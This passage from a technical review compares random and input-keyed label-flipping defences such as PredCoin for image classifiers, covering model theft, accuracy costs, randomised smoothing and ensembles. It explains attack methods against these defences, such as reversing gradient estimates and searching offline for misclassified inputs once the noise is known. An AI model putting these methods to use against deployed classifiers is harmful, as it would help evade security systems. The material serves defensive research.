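| 3 | 80.9% | 93.6% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| 5 | 63.3% | 79.3% | 88.4% | 93.4% |

Asghar and Kaafar conclude that rules such as "same people, same noise" "only marginally impede" averaging. They show that the noise must grow in proportion to the square root of the number of queries to stop the attack. The bureau responded with plans to limit each user's queries, monitor the logs and give unregistered guests only broad totals.

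A classifier that returns labels can't increase its noise in this way. A flip rate of 1/2 is already the most damaging, since above it the attacker can reverse every answer. At lower rates, the census results support the view that independent noise delays but doesn't stop an attacker who has enough different queries. At exactly 1/2, averaging at the true boundary fails, and the Diffix cloning attack is the closer comparison.

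### Stealing a model through false labels

A similar result holds for model theft, where the attacker wants a copy of the classifier. Wang, Yang and Ding (2025) analyse a classifier that uses a flat boundary to sort inputs into two labels. The attacker sends n random inputs and fits a flat boundary to the answers. The error is the worst-case share of inputs on which the copy and the original disagree.

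| Defence | How the thief's error behaves as n grows |
|---|---|
| None | Shrinks in proportion to 1/n |
| Independent flips at a rate below 1/2 | Shrinks in proportion to 1/n |
| A fixed shift of the boundary | Stays in proportion to the share of answers that the shift changes |

They call independent flips "essentially equivalent to No Defense". The theorem concerns how fast the error shrinks, so flips can still multiply the number of queries by a constant. It assumes that a coin decides each flip, but the result should also hold for a secret-key function of the input. Random inputs from a continuous range practically never repeat, so a thief would see the same pattern of answers in both cases. This extension is an inference and not part of the theorem.

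PredCoin flips half of the classifier's answers within a band around the decision boundary and none outside it. An attacker who sends ordinary photographs would mostly get unflipped labels, and could use them to train a copy that locates the boundary to within the width of the band. The attacker could then test attacks on the copy, with no limit on queries, before attacking the real system.

Wang and colleagues find that linked errors in a model's answers protect it from copying better than independent ones do. They tested this on a hate-speech detector that returns probabilities and was trained on about 160,000 comments. Without a defence, an attacker needed only 1,000 queries to build a copy with 85% accuracy, and randomly shuffling some of the probabilities hardly slowed the attack. Their own defence shifts every answer towards the most common class among the attacker's queries. The copy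 then put nearly every comment in that class.

Linked errors are much less effective against someone trying to fool the classifier than against someone trying to copy it. Shifting the boundary spoils a copy because the copier learns the wrong boundary. But an attacker who alters a photograph only has to fool the system as it stands, and can follow the shifted boundary as easily as the original one.

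## What ordinary users lose in accuracy

PredCoin also gives ordinary users some false labels, because its detector flags some of their photographs. Making the choice depend on the input instead of a coin flip produces the same number of these errors on average, but it fixes in advance which photographs get them.

### How large the loss should be

Suppose the detector flags a share q of ordinary images. Among these, the classifier's top-ranked label is right for a share a₁ and its second-ranked label for a share a₂. Without the defence, the flagged images add qa₁ to the accuracy. If the system returns the second label for half of them, regardless of which label is right, they add only q(a₁ + a₂)/2. The loss is the difference:

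qa₁ − q(a₁ + a₂)/2 = q(a₁ − a₂)/2.

Say the detector flags 20 photographs out of 1,000, and the top label is right for 14 of them, the second label for 3, and neither for the other 3. Switching half of the flagged images to their second label leaves 8.5 right on average instead of 14, a loss of 0.55 percentage points across all 1,000. If q is the fraction of images flagged, the loss can't exceed q/2, and it reaches that only if the top label was right for every flagged image. This is unlikely, because the detector flags images for which the top two confidences are close.

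Guo and colleagues give a different limit, (1 − s)/2, where s is the detector's accuracy. This can be too low, because s also depends on how many attack queries the detector misses, and these misses don't affect ordinary users. Their figures for s weight missed attack queries and wrongly flagged ordinary images equally. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary images and misses no attack queries would have s = 95%, so their formula would give a limit of 2.5 percentage points, but the real loss could reach 5.

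### Why a fixed choice costs the same on average

The derivation doesn't depend on where the flips come from, so a coin and a balanced input-keyed rule have the same expected loss. With a secret-key function, the expected loss is an average over all possible keys, but an operator uses only one. For N test images, the loss varies from key to key with a standard deviation of at most ½√(q/N). With 10,000 images and q = 2.16%, that is 0.07 percentage points, so an unlucky key adds little to the loss.

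This holds as long as the flips on any two images are independent. A single fixed seed for all inputs breaks this independence because it flips either every flagged answer or none. The expected loss is the same, but the actual loss is either zero or twice that.

Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan (2019), in *On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic*, prove that replacing the random draw in a two-label classifier with a hash of the input keeps average error rates close to those of the random classifier, provided that no single input makes up a large share of the data. They tested this on six datasets, where the goal was to maximise the sum of four detection rates while treating a protected group like everyone else. On test data, hashing changed that sum by at most 0.005, while always returning the random classifier's more likely answer changed it by up to 0.099.

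### Checking the published losses

Guo and colleagues report these losses for their ResNet-50 classifiers. The last two rows follow from the formula.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without PredCoin | 92.41% | 73% |
| Loss with the coin | 1.16 points | 6.31 points |
| Loss with the parity rule | about 1.7 points | 6.71 points |
| Smallest flagged share that allows the coin's loss | 2.3% | 12.6% |
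| Share of flagged images that the parity rule flipped, if nothing else changed | 73% | 53% |

Random choice reduced accuracy less on two simpler tasks, by 0.17 points on handwritten digits and 0.36 points on German traffic signs. On six publicly available ImageNet models, it reduced accuracy by between 6.27 and 6.38 points.

The CIFAR-10 figures are inconsistent. The detector wrongly flagged 2.16% of ordinary images, so the coin could lower accuracy by at most 1.08 points, slightly less than the reported 1.16. To lower accuracy by 1.7 points, the parity rule would have to change the label of about four-fifths of the flagged images, even if the top label was right for all of them. That share is more than eight standard deviations from an even split, which is too far to be explained by chance.

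The detector may have flagged more than 2.16% of images in the accuracy test. The 2.16% may come from a different threshold, or from images that the classifier had labelled correctly, which tend to lie further from the decision boundary. Guo and colleagues choose the threshold γ with a binary search that allows an accuracy loss of up to 10 points. The search's two branches are presumably swapped, because as printed it raises γ whenever the loss is acceptable, which would push γ towards 1 until the detector flagged almost nothing.

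A different threshold or test set could explain why both losses are too high. It could explain why the parity rule loses more accuracy than the coin only if the threshold or test set changed between the two tests. If neither changed, the parity rule must have been unbalanced, flipping about 73% of the flagged images on CIFAR-10. Guo and colleagues don't report its flip rate, but they describe the two rules' losses as similar, so "1.7" could also be a misprint for 1.17.

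An imbalance that large would also matter for security. If the rule also flipped 73% of the answers in a batch of near-copies, the useful part of the attacker's gradient estimate would shrink to almost half its size and point in the opposite direction. The standard attack would stall, and the defence would seem to work. An attacker who reversed the estimate would need only about 4.6 times as many directions as against an undefended classifier, though nobody appears to have tested this.

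### Errors that don't go away

If the defence flips a coin, a user whose photograph gets a wrong label can send it again and may get the right one. When the detector flags a photograph whose top label is right, the chance of five wrong answers in a row is about 3% with the coin. It is 50% with an input-keyed rule, which gives the same photograph the same answer every time. However, the coin gives 97% of such users at least one wrong answer in five tries, while the input-keyed rule gives half of them none.

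A second try helps only if someone notices the error. A person can see that a photograph shows a cat and not a dog, but a program that receives both labels equally often can't determine which is right.

The classifier makes the same error each time it sees exactly the same input. A user who can take a new photograph usually gets a new choice, but someone with a single file, such as an old scan or a picture that a website has wrongly blocked, can't do this. If the website handles appeals by running the same classifier on the same file, every appeal fails.

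Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) prove in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that hashing can give two almost identical inputs different answers about half the time, even when the original random classifier gave them nearly the same odds. Two people who photograph the same document could get different results, and resubmitting the same photo would not change either result. Wu and colleagues propose a hash that usually gives similar inputs the same value. In PredCoin, this would give similar inputs the same flip, which lets an attacker estimate the gradient.

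Fixed errors can also affect the same person at several services. *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024) argues that using lotteries in decisions such as who receives a limited benefit can reduce the number of people whom every decision-maker turns down. The same reasoning applies to services that adapt one public model and keep its first layer, because under the parity rule they could all mislabel the same photograph. If five services each use a different secret key, the chance that all five flip a given flagged answer is 1 in 32, the same as if each service tossed a coin.

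### What reproducible answers are worth

Errors are easier to investigate when they recur on the same input. Cotter and colleagues list difficulty in debugging and testing among the practical objections to random classifiers. When a user complains about a label, an operator whose defence makes input-dependent choices can run the image again and see whether the error came from the classifier or the defence. With a random defence, the operator would need a log of every random choice to do this. The operator of the input-dependent defence can also store a correction for that image, which will hold as long as the user sends the same file.

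Outside auditors benefit too. *accountable algorithms* (2016), a blog post about research on computerised decisions, describes "procedural regularity", meaning that decisions follow "a pre-announced rule consistently applied in all cases". It adds that cryptography can make it possible to check this while keeping parts of the system secret. According to a London School of Economics blog article, random choices can be reproducible for reviewers and still unpredictable to the people who run the software.

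An operator using PredCoin could publish a hash of the secret key in advance and later show the key to an auditor, who could recompute every flip. The auditor would have to keep the key private, since an attacker who had it could undo the flips. The audit would show that the operator followed the rule, but some labels would still be deliberately wrong.

Whether users are better off with errors that repeat on the same input depends on whether anyone will correct them. A service with human review can correct such an error permanently. Where users cannot appeal, random choices are better for them, because a wrong answer may disappear on the next try.

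### Defences that keep every label

Some defences don't reduce accuracy because they change only the confidence scores. MemGuard is one, and several others try to mislead attackers who see the scores. *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022) reports that a CIFAR-10 network with its defence kept 80.59% accuracy under 2,500 queries of Square Attack, compared with 67.44% for adversarial training. Fu and colleagues later weakened that defence with an attack that tries to lower the reported score gap until progress stops, then tries to raise it, and keeps alternating. On ImageNet, this cut accuracy under attack from 61.7% to 41.5%.

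*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) takes the same general approach, shaping the scores so that the attacker estimates a misleading gradient while correct predictions stay unchanged.

None of these defences affects a hard-label attack, because the labels stay the same. To mislead a hard-label attacker about an image, the system has to return an answer other than its best guess. If it can't tell senders apart, an honest user who sends that image gets the same answer.

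### Running time

PredCoin adds little delay. In Guo and colleagues' tests with batches of 256 images, classification took 1.219 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 1.085 times as long on ImageNet. The detector is equally small in both cases, so it adds proportionally less time to the larger ImageNet workload. Region-based classification, which labels many points around each image and takes a vote, reduced accuracy very little but took 29 times as long on CIFAR-10 and 447 times as long on ImageNet.

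The paper mentions the parity rule's extra addition as a drawback but doesn't time it. The added time should be negligible, because ResNet-50's first layer produces about 800,000 outputs for an ImageNet photograph, while the whole network performs around 4 billion multiplications. A secret-key function would have to process about 150,000 bytes per photograph, which takes an ordinary processor well under a millisecond, and only flagged queries need it.

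### Compared with adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't slow the classifier down, but it reduces accuracy more. In the same tests on CIFAR-10, Guo and colleagues measured a loss of 7.75 points for standard adversarial training and 9.37 for TRADES. They ruled out both methods for ImageNet because training takes too much computation.

Researchers have since published many robust ImageNet models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 184 adversarially trained models with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The attacks come from AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

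| Dataset and largest allowed change | Average accuracy loss | Most robust model: accuracy on ordinary images | The same model under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 7.59 points | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 3.50 points | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 17.47 points | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 8.52 points | 78.80% | 62.12% |

About half of the comparisons use an ordinary model of a similar design because nobody had published one of the same design. In all the ImageNet comparisons, the designs match exactly. The newest models in the collection date from 2024, but researchers still use them as leading examples. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists a robust Swin-L network with 79.7% accuracy on a sample of 1,000 ordinary ImageNet photographs and 62.3% under attack.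 A smaller robust network, ResNet-101, scored 71.0% and 42.2%.

PredCoin's advantage in accuracy is therefore clear on CIFAR-10 but small on ImageNet, where the parity rule loses 6.71 points, less than two points fewer than adversarial training loses on average. Adversarial training also protects against attackers who have a copy of the model. PredCoin takes much less work to add to an existing classifier, but an operator starting from scratch could download a robust Swin-L that labels ordinary photographs more accurately than the 2021 ResNet-50 did even without PredCoin.

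A classifier that uses both methods loses accuracy to each. When Guo and colleagues added the coin version of PredCoin to a TRADES model for CIFAR-10, accuracy fell another 3.93 points, more than three times the drop it caused on the ordinary model, bringing the total loss to 13.3 points. The formula implies that the detector flagged at least 7.9% of ordinary images, probably because adversarial training makes a classifier less confident, which leads the detector to misclassify more ordinary photographs as attack queries.

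## Whether a defence needs its randomness

Replacing a random choice with a fixed one could weaken a defence even if nobody repeats a query, because an attacker with a copy of the system can learn the fixed choice and plan around it. Most of the evidence comes from testing defences that add noise to the input against attackers who have the whole model and know everything except the outcome of fresh random draws. Hard-label attackers know much less, so these tests are harsher than the setting Guo and colleagues designed PredCoin for.

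### Three defences with their noise fixed

Lucas and colleagues made deterministic versions of three published random defences by resetting the random number generator to the same seed before every prediction. They attacked the random and deterministic versions on CIFAR-10 with projected gradient descent (PGD). In PGD, an attacker who has the model changes an image in many small steps, each in the direction that most increases the model's error, while keeping the image within a permitted distance of the original.

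| Defence | What it does with the noise | Result with fixed noise |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | Classifies several noisy copies and takes a vote | Same accuracy under attack as the random version from about 5 copies per vote |
| Energy-based model | Adds noise, then nudges the image towards ones the model rates as more realistic | Almost the same as the random version |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with a diffusion model, a type of image generator | 67% accuracy under attack, against 88% for the random version |

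Randomised smoothing normally uses 100 noisy copies of an image. Lucas and colleagues conclude that its resistance to attack comes from combining many predictions around the same image, and that the noise doesn't have to be new each time.

DiffPure did lose some of its resistance. When the system alternated between two noise patterns, accuracy under attack rose to 83%, and with three it matched the fully random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from removing the noise. But a second pattern can hardly make the classifier itself much stronger. It more likely disrupted the attack, because the attacker planned each step for one pattern and the system then used the other.

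All these tests used the same seed for every image rather than an input-keyed one. With one seed, the system is an ordinary classifier whose scores change gradually as the image changes, so PGD can follow them. If the noise depended on the exact image, each attack step would face a new noise pattern, and PGD would probably do poorly, as it did against DiffPure's alternating patterns.

As with a public hash, though, an attacker who can compute the noise could search for a failing image without sending any queries. If the classifier gets an altered image wrong under 10% of noise patterns, the attacker would need to try about ten slightly different versions of it. No published experiment seems to have compared image-dependent noise with noise generated from a single seed.

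### Attacks that average over the noise

Attackers usually counter a random defence with expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step, the attacker computes the best direction under each of many random draws and follows the average of those directions. Random changes to the input once looked like a strong defence partly because attacks ignored them. Lucas and colleagues describe one such defence that stopped the best attacks of its time until other researchers built the same random changes into the attack.

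Averaging has a limit, though, which Yuezhang and Wei (2025) point out in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. EOT looks for a change that works against the average of all noise patterns, while the system will use only one. They compared EOT with an attack on diffusion-based defences that keeps the noise the same during the attack and the test. The table gives accuracy under attack.

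| Dataset and largest allowed change | Fresh noise, ordinary attack | Fresh noise, EOT | Same noise in attack and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Fixing the noise hardly affected accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which stayed at about 86%. The attacks did so much better because the best change to an image depends heavily on the noise. Changes aimed at two different noise patterns had an average correlation of only 0.08, where 1 would mean they were identical. With EOT, the correlation between the attack's change and the best change for the pattern actually used rose to 0.17.

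The drop to 23.7% is much larger than the one Lucas and colleagues measured. They ran DiffPure's published code with a standard attack and reported 88% for the random version, well above the 70.64% in the original DiffPure paper. Yuezhang and Wei cite a later evaluation that computed the gradient through the entire diffusion process and found 46.84%. The attack Lucas and colleagues used was therefore probably too weak, or the change they permitted too small, for their 67% to be good evidence of how DiffPure performs without its randomness.

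Yuezhang and Wei call the accuracy that remains with fixed noise "bona fide" robustness and attribute the rest to the attacker's difficulty in finding a good direction. With the noise fixed, the diffusion model shrinks differences between similar images, which leaves an attacker less room to reach the boundary. It reduced the radius of a set of altered images from 1.004 to 0.241. Running the diffusion process for 150 steps instead of 10 raised accuracy under attack with fixed noise from 0.1% to 35.3%.

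The remainder still protects an operator who draws new noise for each query, because an attacker with one attempt can't know which pattern will come up. But this protection depends on attacks not improving. Yuezhang and Wei expect that averaging over many more draws would lower the accuracy further. An attacker who can resubmit an image also gets a new draw each time.

### Why known noise voids the smoothing certificate

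Randomised smoothing comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size can alter the label. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) defines the smoothed classifier as

g(x) = the label y with the highest probability P(f(x + noise) = y),

where f is the ordinary classifier, called the base classifier, and the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every colour value. If the winning label has a probability p above 0.5, a condition that *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also gives, the label can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

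σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. With σ = 0.5 and p = 90%, the distance is 0.64. The reason is that moving the image slightly moves the whole cloud of noisy copies slightly, and most of the two clouds still overlap. However the base classifier behaves, p can't fall below 0.5 until the image has moved by the certified distance.

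The smoothed classifier g is deterministic, because p is a fixed number for each image. Randomness comes in only because nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so the operator estimates it from a sample of noisy copies. The certificate then holds with high probability, but only if the image was not chosen to suit the noise patterns in the sample. An attacker who knows those patterns can look for an image on which they give the wrong vote.

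Suppose that 25% of noise patterns give a wrong label for every altered image within the attacker's reach. If the defence takes a vote over 100 randomly drawn patterns, the chance that at least half are wrong for any one of these images is about 1 in 15 million. An attacker facing fresh noise on each submission would need about 15 million submissions to get a wrong vote. If the 100 patterns are fixed and public, the attacker can search the altered images on their own computer. With a limit of 8 steps per colour value, a CIFAR-10 image has 17^3072 altered versions, a number with 3,780 digits, so the small chance of error for each one does not guarantee that all of them get the right vote.

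The search may be hard in practice. Lucas and colleagues found that knowing the noise gave their attacker essentially no advantage once the system used at least 5 copies. They acknowledge that a deterministic version should in principle be easier to attack, and suggest studying how much knowing the seed helps an attacker.

Generating the noise from the image with a secret-key function would largely preserve the original argument. Each altered image would get its own 100 patterns, which the attacker couldn't predict, so finding a failure would again take about 15 million queries. That image would keep failing, because the same image always gets the same noise. This reasoning follows from the definition of a secret-key function, but nobody appears to have tested it on smoothing.

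### Drawing enough noise in advance

A system can use fixed, public noise and still have a guarantee if it draws enough patterns. Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, prove this for any random classifier. The operator draws t sets of random numbers once, runs the classifier with each of them on every query, and returns the majority label. Let |A| be the number of altered versions an attacker can choose from, δ the accepted chance of a bad draw, and η a safety margin. Their theorem requires

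t = (100/η²) × log(|A|/δ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, the attacker can then fool the deterministic version on at most a share δ of images, plus those with an altered version on which the random classifier is wrong more than ½ − η of the time. The chance that the majority is wrong on one altered version shrinks exponentially as t grows, so t only has to grow with the logarithm of the number of versions.

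For the CIFAR-10 case above, with η = 0.25 and δ = 1%, the formula gives about 14 million runs of the classifier per query. The constant of 100 is larger than necessary, and a standard bound on majority votes reduces the number to about 70,000, but that is still far too many for a service. The theorem therefore shows that a classifier doesn't need fresh randomness in principle, but it doesn't give a practical way to replace it.

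The experiment in the same paper used far fewer. The original defence replaces part of a network's first layer with random filters and draws new ones for each query. Ahmadi and colleagues instead fixed the filters before training, trained a separate ResNet-18 for each set, and combined the networks' predictions by vote. The table compares a vote over 11 of these networks with a vote over 30 fresh draws in the original defence, on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

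| | 11 fixed sets of filters | 30 fresh sets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 86.03% | 85.80% |
| Under PGD | 63.02% | 62.49% |
| Under FGSM, a one-step attack | 66.00% | 64.52% |
| Under AutoAttack | 66.96% | 65.91% |

The fixed version did slightly better throughout, but each of its networks had trained with the filters it would use, an advantage the theorem doesn't cover. The AutoAttack figures are also suspicious, because AutoAttack is normally much stronger than a single step of FGSM, yet here it did worse against both versions. Something probably hindered the attack, in which case the true accuracies are lower than reported.

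Neither a fixed seed nor voting over draws made in advance can replace PredCoin's coin. Voting fails because it removes the random errors that PredCoin relies on for protection.

### Two classifiers with different weak points

An example shows when randomness itself adds protection. Classifiers A and B both correctly label a photograph as a cat. Change a makes A return "dog", and change b makes B return "dog", but no permitted change fools both. If the system always uses A, an attacker who knows this can succeed with change a. If the system chooses between A and B with equal probability for each query, either change succeeds only half the time.

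*On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues, 2023) calls this a matching penny configuration, after a game in which two players each show heads or tails and one of them wins if the coins match. The paper proves that a random mixture's risk (its error rate under the best attack) equals the average risk of its classifiers minus a "matching penny gap". For each image, the gap is the share of classifiers that the attacker can fool separately, minus the largest share that a single change can fool at once. In the example, the average risk is 1 and the gap is 1 − ½, so the mixture's risk is ½.

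That risk is for one submission. With more tries, the result depends on how the system chooses between A and B. The following table shows the result for an attacker who knows both classifiers and may alter the image imperceptibly between tries.

| How the system chooses | Success within 1 try | 2 tries | 5 tries | Does a successful image keep working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By a rule the attacker can compute | 100% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
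| One secret choice for all images | 50% | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| By a secret-key function of the image | 50% | 75% | 97% | Yes |
| By a fresh coin toss | 50% | 75% | 97% | Half the time |

If the defence makes one secret choice for all images, the attacker tries change a, and if that fails, change b must work. If a secret-key function makes the choice for each image, the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt about the choice for the next version of the image. If the attacker can compute the rule, then before sending anything they find a version with change a that the rule assigns to A.

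### Mixtures against a single classifier

*Randomization matters* (Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, there is a random mixture of classifiers that does better against its strongest attacker. The theorem covers two labels and an attacker who doesn't randomise. It also assumes that the attacker is penalised for altering images. In the main version, the attacker's score is the error rate minus a penalty λ, between 0 and 1, for each image altered.

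The mixture combines the original classifier, h₁, with a second one, h₂, which is the best reply to the optimal attack on h₁. The system uses h₁ with a probability α greater than both λ and 1 − λ. With λ = 0.2 and α = 0.9, for example:

- Before, each successful attack on h₁ earned the attacker 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- The same attack on the mixture earns 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, because h₂ labels those altered images correctly.
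- An attack that fools only h₂ succeeds 10% of the time and costs 0.2, so it isn't worth making.
- The second classifier mislabels some unaltered images near the old boundary, but leaving such an image alone earns the attacker only 0.1.

This argument depends on the penalty. Without it, the attacker would also make the attacks that fool only h₂, and no value of α would satisfy the condition.

Pinot and colleagues tested a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. They trained the first adversarially and used it 80% of the time. They trained the second in the ordinary way on images that fooled the first. Under PGD attack, the mixture was 55% accurate, compared with 42% for adversarial training alone, but its accuracy on ordinary images was 3 points lower.

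The gain disappeared under a better attack. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) shows that PGD can miss successful changes when it works on the average loss of a mixture. For example, two classifiers might have straight boundaries at right angles, each 0.9 away from the image, while an attacker may move the image by 1. PGD on the average loss moves the image diagonally, about 0.71 towards each boundary, and crosses neither. The test then finds no successful attack, although moving the image straight towards either boundary would fool the system half the time.

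The ARC attack aims to lower the mixture's average accuracy directly. In the paper that introduced it, the two-network mixtures were less robust to ARC than a single network with adversarial training, on all five network designs compared on CIFAR-10. This is probably partly because the second network had no adversarial training of its own, so it was easy to fool once an attack targeted it.

Dbouk and Shanbhag continued to work on mixtures in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023), which derives conditions under which a mixture helps and introduces BARRE, a training method they report works against strong ℓ∞ attacks. The theorem of Pinot and colleagues also still holds, since it concerns a particular combination of ideal classifiers, which their training method only approximates.

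### Two labels and more than two

If there are only two labels and the attacker faces no penalty for changing the input, then for any random classifier there is a deterministic one that does at least as well. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues prove this using thresholds. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers "cat". Each number α between 0 and 1 gives a deterministic classifier that answers "cat" whenever h(x) is greater than α. The random classifier's risk is at least the average risk of these threshold classifiers over all α, so at least one of them has a risk no higher than the random one's.

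When a fair coin chooses between A and B, only two threshold classifiers are possible. One outputs "cat" if either A or B does, and the other only if both do. The first resists both changes in the earlier example, because under each change either A or B still labels the cat correctly. However, it also makes a dog easier to pass off as a cat. Across all images, the average risk of the two threshold classifiers equals the risk of the coin.

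The result depends on the operator being free to use such combinations. In one example, the best straight-line boundary has a risk of 1/3, and a coin toss between two straight lines has a risk of 1/4. A deterministic classifier can match the 1/4 only with a boundary that isn't straight.

With more than two labels, randomness can help. *Unveiling the Role of Randomization in Multiclass Adversarial Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Sammut and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of five equally common images in a ring, each with a different correct label. An attacker can make any two neighbours into the same image, but not any three images. A deterministic classifier must give that shared image one label, so it can't protect both neighbours. At most two of the five images can be safe, so the lowest possible risk is 3/5. If the classifier instead tosses a fair coin between the two labels for each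 shared image, every image gets its correct label half the time, and the risk falls to 1/2.

In larger examples, the difference in accuracy between a random and a deterministic classifier approaches 1/2. In one, the attacker can make any two of K images identical, but never three. A deterministic classifier can protect only one of the K images, while a random one is right half the time on each. The proofs concern finite sets of points, and nobody knows how often real photographs form such patterns.

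A secret-key function doesn't fit neatly into this theory. For an attacker who has the key, it is a deterministic classifier. Where two neighbours in the ring can be changed into the same image, there are usually many such images, each slightly different, and the function gives about half of them the wrong label for either neighbour. With the key, the attacker can find a mislabelled image for every image in the ring, so the risk is close to 1, which is worse than the 3/5 of the best deterministic classifier. Without the key, an attacker with one try succeeds half the time, as against a fresh coin flip. The key therefore provides the benefit of randomness while it stays secret and the attacker has few queries, though no source seems to have made this comparison.

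### Testing a defence that always gives the same answer

Deterministic defences are easier to test. If an attack fails against a random defence, the tester can't easily tell whether few harmful changes to the input exist or the noise hid them. Lucas and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a random defence also test a deterministic version. The results for diffusion models show why, since most of the apparent protection on CIFAR-10 disappeared when the attacker could target the noise the defence used.

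A fixed answer for each image also makes a brute-force search possible. Searching every direction around a CIFAR-10 image is infeasible, so Lucas and colleagues choose between one and six directions at right angles to each other and lay a grid over them. For one direction they use 1,001 points, and for six they use 9 per direction, or up to 531,441 in total. They query every grid point within the permitted distance, then run PGD in the same directions. If the grid search finds wrong labels that PGD misses, the defence is probably hiding harmful changes instead of removing them.

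They tried this on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that other researchers had already broken. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network, which makes the scores jump as the image changes. The table gives the share of vulnerable images that each method found, out of all those that any method found.

| Model | Grid | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10 starts | PGD, 20 starts |
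|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 95% | 63% | 86% | 91% |

PGD with ten starts found everything the grid search found on the undefended model. On the defended model, it missed 9% even with twenty starts, and 17% when the grid search covered six directions. The grid search can check whether another attack is working properly, but six directions out of 3,072 are too few to measure a model's robustness, so a good result on it doesn't mean that a defence is safe.

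The same grid search would suit PredCoin's parity rule or a secret-key function, because each grid point needs only one query, whereas a random coin flip could give a different label each time. A tester could run the grid with the flips switched on and again with them off, then count the wrong labels that appear only when they are on. Near the original image, those would be errors that the defence added. Guo and colleagues tested PredCoin only with attacks that search for a path to the boundary, which could easily miss such isolated errors.

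## Combining input-keyed choices with other defences

Even when repeating a query reveals nothing new, an attacker can still use neighbouring queries, any scores the service returns, and weaknesses in the classifier. Other defences protect against some of these attacks, and an operator can add most of those defences without changing the rule that decides the flips.

### Adversarial training

PredCoin and adversarial training are strong against different attacks. When Guo and colleagues compared defences on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2, TRADES, a form of adversarial training, resisted HopSkipJumpAttack better than PredCoin, but PredCoin resisted Sign Flip Attack better than every other defence they tried. Under ℓ∞, PredCoin roughly matched TRADES against Sign Flip Attack for changes of up to 0.1 and did better for larger ones.

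They then added PredCoin to a TRADES model and ran both attacks under both norms. They report that the coin version made TRADES significantly more robust in all four settings, and that the parity rule also improved it significantly. As with the stand-alone parity test, they show these results only as curves. The coin version slowed classification no more than it did on the ordinary model. They give no accuracy figure for the parity version, but a balanced rule should lower accuracy by about the same 3.93 points as the coin. They describe no test in which an attacker repeats queries to the combined model.

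Adversarial training moves the decision boundary further from ordinary images, and PredCoin makes the boundary harder to find. Adversarial training doesn't depend on any secret, so an attacker who works out how to undo PredCoin's flips still has to fool the TRADES model.

The two methods conflict inside the flagged band, where flips undo some of the TRADES model's correct answers. The model labels about 83% of images correctly. Correctly labelled images that the detector flags make up at least 7.9% of the test set, so nearly one in ten correct answers is affected. An input-keyed rule mislabels about half of these flagged images unmodified, and an attacker can usually get the others mislabelled by changing one or two colour values. TRADES alone would resist nearly all changes that small. The combination therefore probably makes most images harder to attack and these flagged images much easier,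 though nobody appears to have measured the second effect.

### Mixing fixed and random flips

Guo and colleagues suggest combining the parity rule with the original coin flip by applying the rule "for every set number of inputs". They didn't test the combination, and a short calculation shows that it brings back the uncertainty channel.

Suppose a share ρ of flagged queries gets a fresh coin toss and the rest get the image's fixed answer. Suppose also that the system picks between the two independently for each query. A coin toss disagrees with the fixed answer half the time, so each answer differs from it with probability ρ/2. All k answers to a repeated query agree if none of them differs from the fixed answer or all of them do, which has probability

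(1 − ρ/2)^k + (ρ/2)^k.

With ρ = 1/2 and k = 5, this is 0.75⁵ + 0.25⁵, or 24%. With k = 10 it is 6%.

| Share of flagged queries that get a coin toss | 5 answers all agree | 10 answers | 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 25% | 51% | 26% | 7% |
| 50% | 24% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 100% | 6% | 0.2% | almost never |

An attacker who stops at the first disagreement needs 4.3 queries on average at ρ = 1/2, compared with 3 against the pure coin.

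Other ways of mixing the two methods don't help much. If the system alternates between them and the attacker's ten repeats arrive one after another, five of them get a coin toss, and all ten agree only 3% of the time. If the image itself determines whether it gets a coin toss, repeating the query won't reveal that an image was flagged for half of the flagged images, but the attacker can move to a neighbouring image and try again.

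Mixing in coin tosses also does not further degrade the gradient estimate, because a balanced rule already flips half of the answers. It helps only if the attacker can compute the parity digit or keep it constant. The fixed flips then do not hinder the attacker, but the coin tosses still flip answers at a rate of ρ/2. At ρ = 1/2, the attacker needs 1/(1 − ρ)² = 4 times as many sample directions. A secret-key function is a better remedy than mixing because it protects against the same attacker and also gives exact repeats of a query the same answer.

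### Detecting similar queries

The input-keyed rule pushes attackers from exact repeats to neighbouring queries, which are what stateful detection looks for. Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in *Blacklight*, describe a detector that stores a short fingerprint of every query:

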